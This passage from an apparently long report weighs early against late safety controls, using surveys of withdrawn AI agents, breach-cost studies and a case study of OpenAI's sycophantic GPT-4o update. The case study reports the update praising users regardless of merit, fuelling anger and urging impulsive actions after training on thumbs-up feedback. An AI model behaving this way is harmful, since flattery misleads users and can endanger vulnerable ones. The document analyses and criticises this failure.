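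Google's claim that Rust has reduced the density of memory-safety flaws more than 1,000-fold is much less certain. Google compared a historical rate of about 1,000 flaws per million lines of C and C++ with a single flaw, caught before release, in about 5 million lines of Rust. The Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, and a rate based on one flaw is very rough. But even if the true Rust rate were ten times the measured one, it would be about 500 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

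The one flaw also shows why Google still needs protection around the code. Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, would have prevented attackers from exploiting the flaw, and it protects both old and new code.

People were already using Android when it switched to Rust, but the switch avoided most of the problems that late controls cause for users, because phone owners don't notice which language a component uses.

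### False alarms and who pays

The most common complaint about early security checks is that they produce too many false alarms. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) reviewed research on code scanners and found that more than two-thirds of the papers mentioned this problem. Several studies cited in *Memoir* (2026) found that more than half of the warnings on real projects were false.

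*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) measured the burden of false alarms at Tencent, a Chinese technology company whose scanner looks for software faults in general. Of the 433 warnings in the final dataset, 328 were false. The share was more than 90% when the count included warnings the researchers had discarded because the surrounding code was missing or incomplete. Inspecting a false alarm took 10 to 20 minutes on average.

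At the lower error rate, developers would spend about 30 to 60 minutes dismissing false alarms for every real fault, and at 90%, an hour and a half to three hours. In the 171 projects that Menzies and colleagues studied, the median time to find and fix a fault at the first check was about 10 minutes. The companies and methods differ, but a noisy scanner can use up the time that early detection is supposed to save.

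False alarms also make the scanner less effective, because developers stop trusting it and suppress its warnings. In a survey cited by *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), Microsoft developers said they would accept a scanner that missed some faults if it raised far fewer false alarms. Tencent instead accepts more false alarms to avoid missing any fault. The 2026 review also cites research in which developers paid more attention to warnings when their team included someone responsible for security, so a scanner's benefit may depend on staff whose salaries are not included in its price.

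Language models can remove many of a security scanner's false alarms. *QASecClaw* (2026) used language model agents to check a scanner's warnings on a standard set of test programs, and cut false alarms from 560 to 64. The share of warnings that were correct rose from 69.5% to 95.1%. Judging by these figures, the agents also dismissed a few dozen of the nearly 1,300 real vulnerabilities the scanner had found.

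Even with accurate tools, a company may not earn back what it spends on early security. *Is Software Security a Waste of Money?* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an article reporting that John Viega, who worked on product security at the antivirus company McAfee, could not find a return on investment for software security there. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, agreed that small companies needn't worry much about software security but considered it vital for large software companies.

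A company's return also leaves out the harm to its customers. Fedchak and colleagues describe the American retailer TJX, which disclosed in early 2007 that a breach had exposed 45.7 million credit and debit cards. Its sales rose 6% that March. A company looking only at its revenue would have seen little reason to have spent more on security. The rise doesn't prove that shoppers were indifferent to the breach, since sales change for many reasons.

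## Enterprise surveys of abandoned AI projects and withdrawn agents

Most of the software evidence concerns ordinary code, but since 2023 several research and technology companies have surveyed businesses about AI directly, including how many projects they dropped and whether they had to take agents out of service. People who argue for building safety in early often cite these surveys, which cover very different events. Withdrawing a live agent can disrupt customers, whereas a trial project has none. Many of the surveys also come from companies that sell a remedy for the problem they describe.

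### Projects that ended before launch

S&P Global, a financial information company, surveyed 1,006 people online between October 21 and November 25, 2024. It asked respondents whose companies were using or testing AI what percentage of proofs of concept their companies abandoned before production. A proof of concept is a trial project run before deciding whether to put a system into regular use. According to S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), 42% of companies abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% in a similar survey a year earlier. The average company abandoned 46% of its proofs of concept.

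None of these projects could have involved a retrofit, because none had been released. A company that abandons a trial loses what it spent on the trial, but it doesn't have to rebuild a working product or ask customers to change their habits. Some abandonment is healthy, since a trial is meant to show whether a system is worth using. If a company drops a project because nobody can make it safe, its early checks have worked, but the project still counts toward the 46%.

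The question didn't cover why projects ended. Elsewhere in the survey, a fifth of respondents said that a shortage of cybersecurity skills had caused a project to fail or led their company to cancel it. Another 32% said the shortage had caused delays, reduced a project's value or changed its scope. These answers suggest that security work is a real expense before launch, but they don't show whether it would have cost more or less after launch.

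Companies with below-average failure rates were more likely, by over 10 percentage points, to consider compliance and risk when choosing projects. This fits the idea that thinking about safety early prevents trouble later. However, a company that weighs risk may turn down risky projects and never have to build controls for them. Attention to compliance may also be just one sign of careful management, since the same companies considered more factors overall, an average of 4.9 compared with 4.2 for those with more failures. For example, 54% considered whether they had the data a project needed, compared with 42% of the others.

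The survey provides less evidence that haste causes projects to fail. Companies that gave weight to fast delivery had projects fail about as often as those that didn't. Companies with above-average failure rates were 36% more likely than the whole sample to report resistance from staff and 41% more likely to report resistance from customers, so some projects may have ended because staff or customers didn't want them.

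In a widely quoted forecast from June 2025, the research company Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls (Gartner, 2025). The forecast does not separate these reasons, so it would come true even if every canceled project had excellent controls and simply cost too much. Gartner also described most of the projects as early experiments or proofs of concept, so many of the cancellations would again come before launch.

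The announcement mentions a January 2025 poll of 3,412 people who attended a Gartner webinar, which can make the forecast look like a survey result. The poll asked how much their organizations had invested in agents, but not about cancellations. Significant investment was reported by 19% and conservative investment by 42%.

### Gartner's forecast about live agents

In May 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would "demote or decommission" autonomous agents because of governance gaps they found only after incidents. By governance, Gartner means the rules and controls that determine what an agent may do and who checks it. The announcement cites no survey or other data to support the 40% figure.

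The forecast at least describes a retrofit. Gartner sorts agents into four levels: those that only read information, those that recommend actions, those that act once a person has approved each step, and those that act on their own. Demoting an agent means moving it down a level. For the email assistant in the earlier example, that could mean adding the approval step after launch.

This late control might work poorly because, as Gartner analyst Shiva Varma warned, people who approve actions under time pressure can stop checking them properly, creating "a false sense of safety". An approval step present from launch could have the same weakness, so the warning is more about the type of control than its timing. Gartner also warns against early controls that are too strict. Heavy restrictions on simple agents will slow a company's projects and may lead staff to build agents without permission.

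Neither statement includes a cost estimate. A company might demote an agent by changing one setting, or it might have to redesign a whole process, and both would count equally toward the 40%.

### What Sinch asked about withdrawn agents

The Swedish company Sinch has published businesses' answers to survey questions about rollbacks. It surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in 10 countries and six industries in January 2026, according to *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026). All worked at organizations with at least 1,000 employees and were responsible for how those organizations used AI to communicate with customers. Sinch excluded organizations that neither used AI for this purpose nor planned to.

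Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 74% of surveyed organizations had ever rolled back or shut down a deployed agent "due to a governance failure". The rate was 81% among organizations with the most mature guardrails, but maturity was based on executives' own descriptions, and Sinch did not inspect the guardrails.

Sinch (2026) reports that 74% of organizations that had put an agent into production had withdrawn one. The press release's headline omits this condition and applies the figure to "enterprises". The same release reports that 62% of those surveyed had agents in production. If those organizations are the base for the 74%, about 46% of the whole sample had withdrawn an agent. This already exceeds the 40% that Gartner forecast, although Gartner's forecast covers all enterprises and only autonomous agents.

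Sinch also misdescribes the reasons for rollbacks, saying that 31% of the organizations with a rollback blamed leaks of personal or customer data. But the answers, including "no" and "don't know", add up to about 100%, so the 31% must be a share of everyone who answered. Among organizations that had withdrawn an agent, about 42% blamed data leaks and about 22%, rather than the reported 16%, blamed a "lack of auditability", meaning that the organization couldn't trace what the agent had done.

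Those last cases are the closest in the survey to a missing control, because better activity logs might have made the withdrawal unnecessary. But the answers don't show what the organizations did next. They might have added logs and restarted the agent, gone back to an older version or given up. Only the first would be a retrofit, and Sinch did not report what any of these options cost.

A rollback may also be an ordinary part of learning how to run a new product. Gartner analyst Greg Carlucci told the trade publication CX Dive that the high rate of rollbacks was almost a positive sign, because companies wanted to get their agents right. He recommended testing before launch but said that some problems appear only once customers use the tool. If he is right, work before launch could not have prevented all of these withdrawals.

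### Better detection or ineffective controls

Sinch attributes the higher rollback rate among organizations with mature guardrails to better detection, but the guardrails may simply not work. Its press release quotes its chief product officer, Daniel Morris, in support of both explanations. He argues that if governance were the answer, the most mature teams "would roll back less, not more", but he also says that higher rollback rates reflect better monitoring, "not weaker performance". If better monitoring does raise rollback rates, his first argument is poor, because the rates can't show whether governance works.

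Suppose, for example, that each company runs one agent and withdraws it if and only if the company notices a serious fault.

| | Companies with basic guardrails | Companies with mature guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has a serious fault | 90% | 70% |
| Company notices, if there is a fault | 70% | 98% |
| Company withdraws the agent | 63% | 69% |
| Faulty agent stays in service | 27% | 1% |

The withdrawal rate is the share of agents that are faulty multiplied by the share of faults noticed. This gives 63% (0.90 × 0.70) for companies without mature guardrails and 69% (0.70 × 0.98) for companies with them. The companies with mature guardrails withdraw a larger share of their agents even though a smaller share are faulty. The last row matters most to customers, but a survey of rollbacks can't measure it because companies don't know about the faults they have missed.

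Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) offers some support for the detection explanation. In the survey, 77% of technical leaders reported a rollback, compared with 69% of business leaders, which suggests that some executives don't hear about rollbacks. This 8-point gap is slightly larger than the 7-point gap between organizations with mature guardrails and the average, so a difference in who answered the survey could account for part of the guardrail result. However, the gap between technical and business leaders is evidence about whether executives know about withdrawals, not whether companies notice faults.

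Another survey suggests that companies often find out what an agent has done too late to stop it. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) found that 91% of organizations learned of an agent's action only after it happened, while 23% said they enforced AI security at the moment of action. Both explanations would apply to a company with good monitoring but no way to block an action, since it would notice many failures but prevent few of them.

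The detection explanation is limited because companies can detect only faults that exist, however good their monitoring is. If companies withdraw agents only for real faults, at least 81% of those with mature guardrails must have put a faulty agent into service at some point. Better governance could then have reduced the share of companies with a faulty agent from 100% to 81% at most. That would be a modest success, although mature guardrails might still have made the faults rarer or less harmful. The share could also be lower than 81% if careful companies sometimes withdraw agents as a precaution.

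The question is also whether a company has "ever" withdrawn an agent, and companies with more agents have had more chances to do so. If each agent has a 30% chance of being withdrawn, independently of the others, a company with four agents has a 76% chance of having withdrawn at least one. Sinch found that financial companies with more mature guardrails were also further ahead in deploying agents, so this effect could easily produce the pattern without any difference in safety or detection. However, financial companies as a group had a rollback rate of 69%, below average.

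The regional results are weak evidence that governance is useful. In North America, 63% of organizations had withdrawn an agent, the lowest rate of any region, and a regional edition of Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that leaders there were the most likely to report no rollbacks. The edition for Europe, the Middle East and Africa reports that 78% of European engineering teams spent at least half their time on guardrails and safety, slightly below the worldwide share of 84%, and that the wider region's rollback rate was 70%. But regions differ in too many other ways, including their privacy laws, for this comparison to be strong evidence. In France, for example, 90% of organizations had withdrawn an agent, and Sinch attributes many of those cases to enforcement by the country's data protection authority.

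A survey by the accounting and consulting company EY produced the opposite pattern from Sinch's. EY questioned 975 senior executives in 21 countries in August and September 2025, and 99% reported financial losses from AI-related risks. EY says companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees reported far fewer risks. Cybersecurity Dive puts the difference at 30% for companies with defined principles for responsible AI. Monitoring should make companies report more problems. Fewer reported problems are therefore stronger evidence that governance prevents harm than more rollbacks are that it fails. Still, executives who have invested in governance may tend to think it has worked, and EY sells governance advice.

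Sinch's results don't rule out either explanation. To separate them, researchers would need to know how many agents each company ran and for how long, how quickly it noticed each failure, and how much harm the failure did before then. Outsiders could then run the same tests on agents from both groups, so that differences in monitoring wouldn't affect the results. Chance could plausibly explain a 7-point gap if only about 100 companies called their guardrails fully mature, but probably not if 400 did.

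Sinch commissioned the survey and has a direct commercial interest in what companies conclude from it. It sells infrastructure that companies use to send messages and make calls, and it argues that this infrastructure should provide many of the safety functions that engineers now build themselves. It reports that 91% of organizations with a rollback had evaluated or were evaluating new communications providers. Sinch says it did not recruit the respondents or direct the findings.

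The main statistical support for Sinch's sales argument is also weak. Sinch calls satisfaction with communications infrastructure the best predictor of success with AI, based on a correlation of 0.52 between that satisfaction and how confident an organization felt about deploying AI. But in Sinch's own results, confidence was a poor guide to whether an organization had avoided rollbacks, since 75% of the confident organizations had been through at least one. The correlation may mean only that people who are happy with one part of their technology tend to be happy with the rest.

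### Time spent on safety controls

Sinch's survey, *Investing in trust isn't enough* (2026), also comes closest to comparing safety work before and after launch. It reports that 84% of engineering teams spent at least half their time building guardrails and safety controls. At organizations with an agent in production, 38% of teams spent most of their time on this work, compared with 29% at those that had not yet launched one.

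Sinch calls this a "guardrail tax" that grows as companies deploy more agents. The newsletter Agentic Congruence goes further, attributing the tax to adding governance after the agent has shipped. The numbers don't support this. Across all organizations, 35% of teams spent most of their time on safety controls, which is about the weighted average of the 38% and 29% figures. The overall figures therefore seem to include companies that had launched nothing and so had nothing to retrofit.

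The difference between 38% and 29% could reflect some retrofitting, but it could equally reflect the routine upkeep every live agent needs. Companies with agents in production also run them on more channels and may have to satisfy more rules. Sinch compared different companies at a single point in time, so its survey can't show that any company's workload rose after launch. A study that followed the same teams from six months before launch to a year afterward would be far more informative, especially if they recorded the hours spent on new controls, repairs and maintenance separately.

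The estimates are rough. They come from directors and executives, whereas the developers in the 171 projects that Menzies and colleagues studied timed their tasks with a stopwatch. An executive who has recently dealt with a data leak may remember safety work as taking more time than it did. Morris's statement that engineering teams spend "most of their time" on safety systems also overstates the data, because only 35% of teams do, and the 84% includes teams that divide their time equally.

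### What IBM's breach costs measure

IBM's annual study of data breaches puts dollar figures on security practices. The Ponemon Institute, a research organization, collects the data, and IBM sponsors the study and analyzes the results. The latest edition (IBM, 2026) covers 602 organizations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The average breach cost $4.99 million.

Of the 30 factors in the study, DevSecOps, which makes security part of everyday software development and operation, was associated with the largest cost reduction. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that IBM associates it with breach costs $253,805 lower, about 5% of the average. The security company Cycode presents this as proof that early security work saves money, citing the figure in *What the IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report Means* (2026) under a heading that says reducing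 exposure early "still delivers the biggest return".

A return is what a company gains minus what it spent, and IBM did not measure the spending. Its figures for breach costs cover detecting the breach, notifying the people affected, responding to it and losing business. They estimate *H* from the earlier worked example, the harm from an incident, but only the part the company itself pays for. They don't include *B*, the price of building a control early, or *k*, how many times more it costs to build later. Even as an estimate of harm prevented, $253,805 is small. A company with a 10% chance of a breach each year would save about $25,000 a year on average, which wouldn't pay for one security engineer.

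That calculation leaves out any breaches that DevSecOps prevents, and preventing them would probably be its main benefit. IBM studied only organizations that had been breached, so a company whose early security work kept every attacker out would not be in the data. The study could therefore considerably understate the value of DevSecOps.

IBM's figure could also overstate the savings from DevSecOps. IBM compares each factor with the average without adjusting for the others, and companies that adopt DevSecOps probably also have larger security budgets and better staff. In the previous edition, *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), IBM listed a cost reduction for each of 21 practices and tools. Together, the reductions come to about $3.8 million, or 85% of that year's average breach cost of $4.44 million. A company that adopts all 21 is unlikely to cut its breach costs by 85%, because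 the same well-run companies account for many of the reductions. The list also credits "quantum security tools" with a reduction of $196,951. These tools mainly protect against future quantum computers, so they are unlikely to have saved companies that much in breaches that had already happened.

The 2025 edition also contains a much larger figure for DevSecOps. Breaches cost an average of $3.89 million at organizations that used it heavily and $5.02 million at those that used it little or not at all. This gap of $1.13 million is about five times the $227,192 in the same edition's list of factors. The larger figure compares high use with low or no use, while the smaller one compares a factor with an average, but a reader could still choose whichever suited an argument. Neither figure adjusts for differences between the companies.

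DevSecOps also isn't limited to building controls in before release. A company can adopt it years after launching a product and use it to add controls to old software. It also includes security work on systems already in operation, so someone could cite the same $253,805 to defend retrofitting.

### Missing access controls

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that about one organization in five had suffered a breach involving an AI model or application, and that 92% of those organizations lacked proper access controls. Access controls determine who can use a system and what they can reach with it. ComplexDiscovery describes the controls in question as limits based on a person's role and login checks that require more than a password.

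The 92% of organizations with AI breaches that lacked access controls should be compared with the share of all breached organizations that lacked them. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that only four in 10 of all breached organizations limited access to their AI systems, which puts that share at about 60%. Missing controls were therefore more common among organizations with AI breaches, but most breached organizations lacked them.

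Applying both percentages to the 602 organizations suggests how strong the link might be. About 126 had an AI-related breach, and about 116 of those lacked access controls. In the whole sample, about 361 lacked access controls and 241 had them. The rate of AI-related breaches would then be 32% among organizations without access controls and 4% among those with them.

The large difference between the two percentages may not be due to access controls. The percentages may not measure the same thing, because an organization that has just been breached through its AI system is likely to decide that its controls were not "proper", even if it would have called them adequate a month earlier. Companies with weak access controls probably have other weaknesses too. ComplexDiscovery also notes that the researchers chose the organizations by judgment rather than at random, and that all governance figures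 are self-reported.

Access controls are still a plausible defense, because a system is harder to attack if the attacker can't reach it. But IBM compares only companies that had access controls with companies that didn't, so a company that added them a year after launch, but before any attack, would count as having them. If anything, the figures suggest that adding controls late is far better than never adding them.

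IBM reports that the two most common causes of the attacks were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27% of cases) and badly configured cloud services (also 27%). Both are problems in the system around the model, so a company can often fix them without retraining the model. The costs of a retrofit would then resemble those of ordinary security work.

The study also gives reason to doubt the earlier worked example's assumption that a single incident would prompt a company to add the missing control. In the 2026 edition, 64% of organizations planned to spend more on security after their breach, up from 49% in the 2025 edition. Some of the others may have fixed the problem within their existing budgets. But if many did nothing, the cost of waiting includes the harm from further incidents, which makes building the control early more attractive than the example suggests.

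### The question that surveys leave out

No published survey appears to compare the cost of adding the same safety control before and after launch, and the closest ones measure something else. Deloitte, for instance, says that retrofitting oversight is likely to be "a slower, costlier route" than designing it at the start. It cites its survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, in which 21% said their organizations had a mature governance model for agents. That figure shows how many companies feel prepared, but it does not show whether retrofitting costs more.

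In a survey of nearly 1,000 business leaders by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, 46% said governance or compliance barriers had contributed to AI projects failing or underperforming, according to the Journal of Accountancy. This was the most commonly chosen factor. It could mean that companies added controls too late and had to redo their work, or that early controls stopped useful projects or made them worse, and these explanations would call for opposite advice.

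A useful survey would ask about specific controls, such as an approval step for outgoing email. For each one, the company would report when it launched the product, when it added the control, how many hours it spent adding and then maintaining it, what customers had to change, and what harm occurred before the control was in place. Companies that run several similar agents would be especially valuable, because some of their agents will have launched with the control and others will have received it later. The same engineers and managers would be responsible for both groups, so comparing them would remove much of the effect of some companies being more careful than others.

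Such a survey would need to count delay as a cost of building early. *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says* (Sivesind, 2026) reports that AvePoint, which sells data management software, surveyed 750 enterprise leaders. AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) found that 86% of organizations had delayed releasing agents, by nearly six months on average, because of problems with data security and data management. The organizations may have spent part of that time cleaning up old data, which they might have needed to do anyway.

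Even a shorter delay can change the decision. Suppose the email assistant in the worked example would earn $20,000 a month, and building the approval step first would delay the launch by three months. The lost earnings raise the cost of the early control from $100,000 to $160,000, which equals the expected cost of waiting when an incident would do $500,000 of harm.

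## OpenAI's withdrawal and repair of GPT-4o

OpenAI has published enough about GPT-4o to trace one product from an incident through its repair. The company began releasing an updated version of the model to ChatGPT users on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The update was sycophantic, meaning it praised users and agreed with them whether or not they deserved it. OpenAI later wrote that the new version also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when someone jokingly pitched a cafe serving soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

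OpenAI watched usage and complaints over the weekend. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday, about three days after the release began, and started restoring the previous version on Monday. It had removed the update by Tuesday, the sixth day of the release.

### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI's engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. The automated tests covered math, coding, chat performance and personality. The safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also included questions about suicide and health. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving small groups of users different versions and comparing their reactions. A version known internally as HH won. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

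Staff who test each model by hand were less happy with it. According to OpenAI, some of them said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy because some testers were more concerned about its tone and style. Three employees described a clearer warning to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The difference matters because a company has less excuse for overriding a specific objection than a vague one. In both accounts, OpenAI released the update because the user data looked good.

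None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged it, and the company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. But that research was not yet part of the release process, so the testers had only an impression to weigh against favorable numbers.

Those numbers were a poor guide because flattery improves what an A/B test measures. In experiments by Cheng (2025), people who talked to sycophantic models rated the answers as better, trusted the models more and were more willing to use them again. They also became less willing to apologize or otherwise repair a conflict with someone else, which an A/B test doesn't record.

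OpenAI had relied on user approval partly to train the update and also to judge whether the training had worked. During training, it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and several other changes, each of which looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

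The chatbot's memory of past conversations may have contributed. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. Later research described in MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* found that conversation history made four of five models more agreeable, and that a stored profile of the user had the largest effect. Tests on new accounts only could therefore miss some of the flattery that regular users receive.

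After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and A/B test results were good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

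### What the rollback left in place

The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in math, science and coding. The rollback was quick partly because it removed only the worst of the problem. GPT-4o remained the default model for about 100 more days, until GPT-5 replaced it on August 7.

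The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't establish that the chatbot caused the crises, and HH is unlikely to explain most of them because it lasted less than a week. OpenAI's leaders had started receiving puzzling emails from users in March, before HH existed. If flattery contributed to the harm, the versions before and after HH probably matter more, because people used them for much longer.

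GPT-5 was a more substantial repair. PCWPlus' Hungarian news report *Egy korszak véget ér* cites OpenAI's own measurements. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early data from actual use, the share fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

### Answers to users in distress

On October 3, 2025, more than five months after the rollback, OpenAI deployed a further update, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). It concerned users who showed signs of psychosis or mania, were thinking about suicide or self-harm, or had become emotionally reliant on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed over several months by writing ideal answers, rating the models'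 answers or advising on the approach. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers, then used them to train the model and measure the result.

OpenAI measured the improvement by estimating how often answers in actual use fell short of its guides, having clinicians grade answers in difficult conversations, and running automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

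| Area | Fall in undesired answers in actual use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Fall in undesired answers as graded by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Acceptable answers in automated tests, August's GPT-5 and October's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

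The clinicians found the smallest improvements, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o, which was older than the August version of GPT-5. They may have judged more strictly than the automated grader or seen harder conversations. GPT-5 may also have been worse than GPT-4o at some of these conversations at first. The clinicians' grades are the better evidence because the automated tests check answers against the same guides that OpenAI used in training. But the clinicians agreed with one another about whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

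About half to three-fifths of the undesired answers remained, according to the clinicians' grading. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the model would fail much less often in ordinary use. Still, the company estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even a low failure rate would affect many of them.

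In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations, and in October it reported more than 95% reliability on a new set of long, difficult ones. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over many messages. In a later post, OpenAI called recognizing such risks a "difficult, long-term challenge". It had started using what it calls safety summaries to help with this. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries, which suggests that some controls added after release may have very little effect on ordinary users.

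### Removing a model that people relied on

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users without warning. Within hours, thousands of people protested online, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% expressed an attachment to it, for example as a companion. One user wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter," and another, who had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business, called its removal "a huge blow".

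OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days, but users who chose it sometimes got answers from another model. In September, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Some users resented this retrofit. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 through March 2026. About 8% of those clear enough to classify were mainly about rerouting and other interventions that changed how the model behaved.

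On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered more warmth and more control over tone, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so that share probably represented hundreds of thousands of people. The figure may also understate demand, because *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) indicates that OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users.

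The additional six months and the two weeks' notice did not prevent a second protest. Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship with the model, and 28% said nothing else was equivalent. Some people tried to recreate it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Developers could still reach GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But Wu notes that the newest fixed version there dated from November 2024, so it was not the one people had been using in ChatGPT.

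Both studies cover people who cared enough to post. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, with an average of almost 10 posts each. The studies are good evidence of why some users objected, but they can't show how many ChatGPT users felt the same way.

OpenAI withdrew the HH update in April after a few days, before anyone could have built habits around it, and its most vocal users were glad to see it go. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it in August. The comparison isn't clean, because the April rollback gave people back a familiar model while the August change took one away. But it fits Boehm's explanation that late software changes cost more because other things come to depend on what has to change. With GPT-4o, those things included people's working routines and attachments.

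The warmth people valued in GPT-4o was hard to separate from its tendency to validate them too much, whereas few users want to keep the flaw that an ordinary security patch fixes. Many who received the safer model complained that it was cold, and OpenAI then had to restore some warmth.

It is harder to decide whether the lost attachment should count as a cost of the repair. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considered the attachment itself a safety concern, because a model that is good at emotional connection can lead its users to oppose its removal. If an attachment was harming someone, losing it may have helped them in the long run. That doesn't apply to the person whose business relied on GPT-4o, and even a harmful attachment can be painful to lose. If OpenAI had repaired the model earlier, fewer people would have come to rely on it or formed a harmful attachment to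 it.

### The costs on record

The best-documented burdens are time and disruption. The rollback took about a day, GPT-5 came more than three months later, and the distress update came almost two months after that. OpenAI kept an older model available for six months after trying to remove it. Its accounts don't include the hours engineers spent on this work, the clinicians' pay or the number of customers who canceled their subscriptions.

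OpenAI's managers thought the safer model was hurting the business. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees the new version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Turley also said OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, so competition was another possible reason for weak growth.

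The legal costs are still unknown. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. OpenAI later wrote that a court had combined a number of mental health cases into one California proceeding and that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. These cases concern conversations with ChatGPT in general, so their costs should not all be attributed to the April update.

### Whether an earlier test would have been cheap

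A basic test for flattery can be inexpensive. Anthropic had one in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own when it released HH. For example, Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 personal conflicts from an online forum and had each model judge every conflict twice, once as told by each side. A model counted as sycophantic if it told both sides they were in the right, so no one had to grade the answers. Running a few thousand short prompts costs very little compared with training a model.

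Choosing the right test is harder. Klem and Peters cite two published tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Google's Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other. One mainly measures whether a model gives in to a user's factual claims, and the other whether it protects the user's self-image, so a model could pass the first and still praise every business idea.

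A test also doesn't fix a model that flatters. If OpenAI had run a good test in April, it could have held back HH, the updated version, though this would have delayed the update's other improvements. Its users would still have had GG, the previous version, which should also have failed a strict test. In an article published just after the rollback, Goldman (2025) quoted an expert who warned that even training a model not to flatter might only teach it to avoid flattery "when it'll be obvious".

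In terms of the earlier worked example, *k* was probably close to 1 for the test, because a test sits outside the product and costs about as much to write after an incident as before. The reason to write it early was the harm, *H*, that it might have prevented. OpenAI's account supports this reading. The company writes that it hadn't made sycophancy testing part of deployment and that launching despite the testers' doubts was "the wrong call". It never suggests that a sycophancy test was too expensive or technically out of reach.

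OpenAI also had earlier warnings about emotional dependence. In 2020, its staff debated the risks of Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create AI companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested the technology's responses to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that some contained disturbing, detailed guidance. Some of the harm to users, Krueger told the Times, "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." OpenAI may not have known how common such use would become, but it knew about the danger before it released ChatGPT. This weakens the excuse that it could learn how people would use the product only after release.

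### Flattery in later models

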